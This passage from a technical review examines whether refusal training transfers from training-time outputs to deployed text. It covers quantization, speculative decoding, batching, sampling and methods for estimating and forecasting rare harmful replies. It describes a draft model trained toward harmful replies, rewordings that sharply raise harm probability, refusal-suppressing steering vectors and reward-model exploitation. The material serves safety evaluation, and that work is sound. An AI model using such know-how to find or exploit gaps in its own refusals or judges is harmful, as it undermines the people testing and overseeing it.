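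Importance weighting interrupts this loop only while the ratios stay close to 1. A standard check is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio. It equals 1 when every ratio is 1 and falls when a few large ratios dominate. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it dropped below one half at step 11, when importance weighting began to fail. Copying the current weights to the generator whenever it dropped below one half prevented the collapses. These were short runs on one kind of puzzle, so the threshold may not apply elsewhere.

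Developers cap the weights because some ratios are very large. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that the factor $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ averaged 7 while its square averaged 9.2 million. Without a cap, a few tokens could dominate an update. Their method uses the cap $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen constant, so the limit is tighter for high-probability tokens. Of the corrections they compared, this one had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they tried. In the VeXact experiments, capping the weights and discarding replies with a large total mismatch came close to training without any mismatch, though this can throw away useful replies.

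Developers can also reduce the difference at its source by running both programs in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits than the usual BF16 but covers a narrower range. They can also use routing replay, which makes the trainer use the same experts as the generator. Yu and colleagues describe both methods as effective to some extent. VeXact removes the difference completely, but it fixes the order of every calculation, which slows generation.

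A different training objective may make much of this unnecessary. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, treat the generator's policy $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ as the reference policy and minimize

$$\sum_i\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_i\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y_i)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $\hat V(x)$ is a baseline estimated from several replies. If the baseline is accurate, the exact RLHF solution minimizes this loss even though the replies came from the generator, so the method needs no importance weights. It scored higher than GRPO with importance weighting on three mathematics competitions. In coding, it worked with a generator as many as 400 updates out of date. Old samples are therefore not harmful in themselves. The damage depends on how the algorithm uses them.

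These reinforcement learning studies measured rewards, accuracy and training stability on mathematics, puzzles and code, but not refusals. Although any developer would notice a total collapse, the studies don't show whether a milder mismatch weakens safety training while the reward still looks normal.

### Refusals when the batch changes

If a product runs the same engine at the same precision as the training generator, users receive text from nearly the same distribution that reinforcement learning scored. But products often use a different engine or precision, which can change even replies generated with greedy decoding.

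In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 520 harmful requests in batches of eight, then shuffled the requests and repeated the test. At 16-bit precision, 92% of the replies were identical in both runs, and the refusal verdict changed for one request. With a common 8-bit method, 4% were identical, and the verdict changed for 35 requests. The model refused 15 of those requests only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order, so the overall refusal rate changed by one percentage point.

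The 8-bit method rounds the network's intermediate values as well as its weights, which can turn a tiny difference into a different token. In separate multiple-choice tests, batching had almost no effect on a 4-bit method that rounds only the weights. Changing the batch therefore adds to the refusal flips between repeated greedy runs described earlier, but there was no sign in this test that it makes a model less safe on average.

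### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the main model checks together. With greedy decoding, the main model should accept a proposed token only if it would have picked that token itself. With sampling, a strict acceptance rule in theory preserves the main model's probabilities exactly, but faster rules relax that requirement. The safety concern is that text from a poorly aligned draft model could reach the output.

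In June 2026, Kadadekar tested this with greedy decoding in one version of vLLM (*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*). The first round had 16,783 samples and the second had 48,072, of which 44,066 had a matching control. Kadadekar found no detectable change in refusals in either round. In the first round, speculative decoding under the strict rule produced exactly the same text as the main model alone in 90.7% of 2,859 comparisons. Of the 267 replies that differed, 10 received a different safety verdict.

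The most demanding test used a draft model trained to prefer harmful replies. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original draft model. When it proposed tokens for an unchanged main model, the main model's check worked as intended, and all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the original draft model.

The sample count makes the evidence look broader than it is. Half of the second round, 24,036 samples, came from rerunning the same models with two random seeds, which gave identical text under greedy decoding. The refusal test had only 100 prompts, and individual comparisons could reliably detect only changes of about 7 to 8 percentage points or more. The 4,006 samples from a 70-billion-parameter model had no control, so they can't show whether speculative decoding changed its refusals. Kadadekar did not test sampling, where a relaxed acceptance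 rule gives the draft model more influence.

### Quantized copies

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. For example, 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Developers often test the original model while users run a quantized copy, so the practical question is still whether alignment carries over to the text users see. A difference between the original and the copy isn't strictly a transfer gap, though, because rounding changes the weights.

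Studies that compared refusals before and after quantization disagree even on the direction of the change. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with three to four billion. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared several formats of Qwen3-4B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models fulfilled:

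| Study | Model and format | Prompts | Original | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight small models, 4-bit | Direct requests | 28.0 | 30.6 |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | Disguised requests | 45.0 | 34.8 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 8-bit | SORRY-Bench | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AWQ | SORRY-Bench | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, plain 4-bit | SORRY-Bench | 14.7 | 19.0 |

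AWQ uses sample data to choose the rounded values. The three rows for Qwen3-4B come from 300 prompts, so the largest difference is only 13 replies. In the same study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 56.7% to 77.6% with the plain 4-bit format. But the share of repetitive, incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%, so the judge may have counted some garbled text as compliance.

The choice of detector also affects the result. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, refusals fell by 4.7 points according to a keyword detector. After correction with human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The correction rests on 90 labelled replies to harmful requests and assumes that the detectors are equally reliable at both precisions. An error of 2.6 points in that assumption could account for the whole rise in harmful compliance. The effect also varied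 widely between models. By the keyword detector's count, refusals fell by 18.5 points in one model and changed by 1.2 points or less in four others.

Kaya first noticed the Llama model's shift on 200 prompts and confirmed it on 400 new ones. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The other two models showed no significant change on these prompts, although one of them became easier to push past a refusal in a separate test. No 8-bit copy shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests.

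To learn what caused the shift, Kaya added errors of the same size, but in different patterns, to the original weights. Six shuffled or random patterns changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, averaging near zero. Adding half of the real rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed the model's probabilities for ordinary text. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular rounding error, and a standard check of the model's predictions can miss the shift.

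General text quality is no better a guide. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) evaluated 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models. In seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or a similar method called GPTQ, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved. Refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in copies that used Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format. Language models judged all the replies, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but a second judge model confirmed every large drop.

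Earlier work also found that the quantization method matters. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Llama and Mistral models and found that no single one was best at 4 bits. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a way to repair safety after quantization.

Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change. The two studies used different prompts and judges, which could explain part of the difference. But each copy also has its own rounding error, so a safety result for one copy may not hold for another with the same label.

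## How to measure the gap

Few of the experiments so far measured a transfer gap directly. Some compared differently trained models, some changed the prompts between training and testing, and some scored the surrogate outputs and the emitted text with different software. A direct measurement uses one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), one set of prompts and one judge, and changes only which of the two outputs the judge scores.

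### A paired comparison

For each prompt, the tester draws several surrogate outputs of the kind that training scored. The tester also draws several emitted replies, using the product's own decoder, software and numerical precision. Let $\bar s_i$ and $\bar e_i$ be the average scores of the two sets for prompt $i$. Over $P$ prompts, the estimated gap and its standard error are

$$\hat G=\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}d_i,\qquad d_i=\bar s_i-\bar e_i,\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{\text{sd}(d_i)}{\sqrt P}$$

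If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.015, and the 95% confidence interval extends three percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to one point takes 3,600 prompts. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because a difficult prompt tends to lower both scores and subtracting one from the other removes the shared effect. The individual differences also show gaps of opposite sign that cancel in the average.

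| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | The scores came from differently trained models |
| Same prompts | One set of prompts was easier |
| Same judge | Two scorers applied different standards |
| Second judge, not used in training | The replies exploit flaws in the first judge |
| Second batch of emitted text | The difference is only noise |
| One change at a time | Another difference in tokens, prefix, decoder or software caused the gap |

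The second judge checks for a faulty reward model. Suppose the reward model used in training gives both the surrogate output and the emitted text 0.9, while the second judge, which was not used in training, gives the emitted text 0.6. The transfer gap is zero, but the trained model has probably learned to write replies that the reward model overrates.

Comparing the second batch of emitted text with the first shows how much the scores vary by chance. The true gap between them is zero, so any difference in their scores comes from sampling or from a judge that labels the same text inconsistently, as Larsen's sometimes did.

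If a product samples its replies, it should be tested on sampled replies. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that tests using greedy decoding falsely indicated successful alignment and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model). It proposes measures with statistical guarantees about the whole distribution of replies.

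If the decoder causes the gap, the tester can look for the tokens responsible. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, defined the sampling risk of a prefix $h$ as

$$R(h)-\mathbb E_{v\sim p(\cdot\mid h)}\big[R(hv)\big]$$

where $R$ is the score after greedy decoding completes the reply and $v$ is a single sampled token. For the hypothetical model that opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, the risk is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 at the first token and zero afterwards.

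Troshin and colleagues used the measure on mathematics, at points where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about to write a whole number. Sampling at some of these points turned correct answers into wrong ones. They examined only problems that the model solved under greedy decoding, where the risk can't be negative. A safety version should also cover prompts that the model answers harmfully under greedy decoding, since sampling can add refusals there.

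### The missing test for soft tokens

Butt and colleagues ran their mathematics models in every combination of training and test mode. The equivalent test for alignment would train a chat model through blended tokens to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The harmless requests are there to catch a model that learns to refuse everything. The tester would then freeze one checkpoint and score it on new prompts with:

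- soft tokens at the relaxation temperature used in training, and at τ = 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1
- straight-through tokens
- ordinary sampling at T = 1, and then the product's own decoder

The straight-through run mainly checks the software, because its forward pass already uses hard tokens sampled at T = 1, whatever the value of τ. Its scores should match those from ordinary sampling, except for differences caused by chance or by a limit on the vocabulary, such as Nel's 256 tokens. If they don't match, something besides blending differs between the runs.

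The reward model has to score both the blends and the text, because an outside judge can score only the text.

A soft reply also differs from text in two ways. The language model continues from blends, and the reward model scores them. Two mixed runs would separate these effects. In the first, the language model continues from blends, but the reward model receives the top token at each position. In the second, the language model continues from sampled tokens, and the reward model receives the blends. A gap only in the first run would suggest that the language model stores information in its blends, as Havrylov and Titov suspected of their networks. A gap only in the second would suggest that the reward model is the source.

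The tester should score the untrained model in the same way, because a reward model can misjudge blends before any training has taken place. These invented results show why:

| Result | Soft score, before → after | Emitted score, before → after | Gap after training | Gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.90 | −0.10 | All |
| B | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.65 | +0.15 | Half |
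| C | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.40 | +0.40 | None |

Result A would be evidence of transfer even though its gap isn't zero, because the gap was already −0.10 before training. Result C would be evidence against transfer, and so would a rise in the reward model's score for emitted text without a rise in refusals according to the outside judge. If the gap in result B shrank steadily as τ fell, blending would be the likely cause. A gap that stayed the same at τ = 0.1, where most blends are nearly hard tokens, would suggest another cause.

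The on-policy baseline is a copy of the same starting model, trained on its own sampled text until its training reward also reaches 0.80. It shows how well a model with that reward normally behaves. If the soft-trained model earns the same reward on emitted text as the baseline, but the outside judge finds that it refuses less often, then training through the reward model's gradients exploited more of the reward model's flaws than on-policy training did. Each method needs several training runs with different random seeds.

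### Risk over repeated attempts

If one reply to a prompt is harmful with probability $q$, it is safe with probability $1-q$, and $k$ independent replies are all safe with probability $(1-q)^k$. The chance of at least one harmful reply is therefore

$$r_k=1-(1-q)^k$$

For $q$ = 1% and $k$ = 16, this is $1-0.99^{16}$, or 14.9%. A user who can press a "regenerate" button faces this higher risk.

The value of $q$ must be for a single prompt, because putting an average over prompts into the formula can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose a model always answers one of a hundred harmful prompts and always refuses the other 99. Its average failure rate is 1%, but 16 attempts at a randomly chosen prompt still produce harm only 1% of the time.

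The same reasoning shows how little a clean test proves. If $n$ independent samples contain no failure, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

Even after 300 safe replies to a prompt, the model's failure rate on that prompt could be about 1%, which would mean about a 15% chance of at least one failure in 16 attempts. A prompt refused 20 times out of 20 has a perfect Safety Stability Index, yet its failure rate could be nearly 14%. Repeating a greedy-decoding test with different seeds doesn't increase the sample size, because the replies aren't independent.

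For rare failures, the tester should also report the ratio of the two failure rates. If the surrogate output fails once in a million times and the emitted text fails once in 10,000, the transfer gap is less than 0.01 percentage points. But over a million requests, the emitted text would produce about 100 failures rather than the one expected from the surrogate score.

### The deterministic illusion index

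Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, proposed an index in January 2026 for the risk that a greedy test misses. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$I(k)=\frac{R_{\text{sampled}}(k)-R_{\text{greedy}}}{R_{\text{sampled}}(k)}$$

where $R_{\text{greedy}}$ is the share of attack prompts with a harmful greedy reply and $R_{\text{sampled}}(k)$ is the share with at least one harmful reply in $k$ samples. An index near 1 means that almost all the risk comes from prompts that passed the greedy test. These are five of the seven models in their results:

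| Model | Greedy harm | Harm in any of eight samples | Difference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 19% | 45% | 26 points | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 0.89 |

From Mistral to DeepSeek, the difference hardly changes, and the index rises mainly because the greedy rate falls. This weakens Joshi and colleagues' conclusion that more of the risk is hidden in more capable models.

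The index also compares one greedy reply with the worst of eight sampled ones, so it rises with the number of attempts even when the decoder makes no difference. If a model gave harmful replies to 5% of prompts under greedy decoding, and each sampled reply had a 5% chance of being harmful on every prompt, the transfer gap would be zero. The index would still be 0.85, because at least one of eight samples would be harmful 34% of the time. Llama's 32% over eight samples could come from a harm rate as low as 4.7% per sample, which is below its greedy rate of 6%.

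The figures may not be measurements. The table's caption refers to "our simulations", and the contents of a similar table on reasoning are described as "simulated values". According to another caption, harm for many models reaches 10–30% with 16 or 32 samples, but in the table six of the seven models are already above 30% with eight. The formula for repeated attempts is sound, but these numbers are poor evidence of how much risk greedy tests miss.

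### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide much better evidence. They gave five chat models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without any tricks to defeat refusals. Each model produced one greedy reply and 10,000 samples per request at T = 1. The table shows the share of requests with a harmful reply, according to a judge model:

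| Model | One greedy reply | Any of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can depend on the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples each.

These columns also compare one reply with the worst of many, so they measure the risk from repeated attempts, not a transfer gap. With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe replies would flag about 63% of requests even if every reply were safe. The judge seems to do better than that, since 82% of Olmo's requests had no flagged replies. If its false-alarm rate is uniform, that rate is at most about one in 50,000. False alarms could then account for at most 18 of Llama 3.1's 74 percentage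 points. But the judge could make more mistakes on one model's wording than on another's.

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\rho(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

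Here $\rho$ is the altered model and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives harmful replies with probability 0.0001, the altered one with probability 0.2, and the ratio of the original model's probability to the altered model's is the same for each harmful reply. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model are then harmful, each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would see no harmful replies 95% of the time.

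The researchers alter the model by adding a vector to its internal state that makes refusals less likely. They can also mix the two models' probabilities, or use the altered model for only the first tokens and let the original finish the reply. Both options keep the ratios from becoming extreme. An automatic search on 10% of the requests chooses the settings.

The estimates generally agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, in tests with 20 harmless but leading prompts for each. But the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful replies in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers didn't test reasoning models or long conversations. A product that excludes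 improbable tokens could also fail at a different rate from the one estimated at T = 1.

Another model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat refusals, and these small changes often shifted the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's risk on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. Both sides of a transfer-gap test therefore need exactly the same prompts, and the prompt set should include several wordings of each request.

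### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even perfect estimates for a thousand prompts don't cover the millions that users will write. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, published in February 2025, extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment. They call the chance that one sampled reply to a given prompt shows a given behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. They convert it to a score,

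$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line. This follows from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about maxima, if the largest scores behave like those of a common type of distribution called Gumbel. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then

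$$\log\frac1n=a\,Q(n)+b$$

and extending the line gives the score for a larger $n$.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

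Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true worst-prompt risk. The share was 72% in the fuller results, which included smaller tests.

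The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so these forecasts tend to err in the cautious direction, by being too high. But their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average.

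The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The largest deployment in the experiments had 500,000 prompts, some of them repeats, so extending the line to billions is untested. Angell and colleagues also predicted the risk of unseen prompts, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%, and found good agreement. But they split the set at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both parts, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

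### Probabilities in place of generated text

Jones and colleagues calculated most of the elicitation probabilities in their experiments without having the model generate replies. One substitute was the probability of a fixed sentence containing the harmful information. Another was the probability of that sentence's most informative word, given the sentence up to that point. Each takes a single calculation, but both are surrogate outputs because the model doesn't write the text being scored.

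The probability of a fixed sentence and the probability of a keyword can be wrong in opposite directions. The sentence's probability understates the risk because it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, even one that only swaps the order of two ingredients. The keyword's probability is calculated as if the harmful sentence had already begun. For a model whose refusals depend on its first few words, this can greatly overstate the risk when the user can't write the start of the reply.

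Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with generated text. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and they counted a reply as harmful if it contained the keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the worst prompt's elicitation probability in deployment was above one half, the forecast was also above one half 75% of the time. The keyword is a rough check, since a useless answer could contain it.

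They also forecast power-seeking and similar behaviour from the probability a model assigned to the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. They caution that these choices may not match how the model responds to open-ended prompts. As with ranking accuracy, a model can favour the right option without writing the right reply.

To check a probability-based test, a tester can sample replies to some of the same prompts and compare the results. If the two methods give different levels but rank the prompts in a similar order, the tester can still use the probability-based score to choose which prompts to sample more thoroughly, but shouldn't report it as a failure rate.

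### Rare inputs under greedy decoding

A product that uses greedy decoding can also have rare failures, if only a few unusual inputs trigger them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the chance that a random input makes a model produce a particular token. They used three small transformers and eight kinds of random input, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities on over four billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens.

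Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the token and then apply importance sampling. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't need such inputs. It splits the network's final internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. In this way, 65,536 inputs could yield over four billion artificial states. QLD treats the two parts as independent, although they are only uncorrelated. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD.

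Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because a triggering input can be practically impossible to find. They also think these methods could be useful in training, because developers could adjust a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output without first finding an example of one.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The original comparison had corrected the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined chance of one in a million. At each step, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and generates new ones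 near them.

Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. The original comparison used the loss

$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1$$

for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. QLD tends to overestimate, so it beat Parulekar and Liu's method under this kind of penalty. When both errors cost about the same, the new method won on two of the three models and tied on the third. A developer worried about missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably choose QLD, despite its false alarms.

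These experiments covered single tokens in models with at most four layers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies rare-event methods to complete replies. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a small model trained on simple stories, so they don't yet show how well the approach would estimate failures to refuse.
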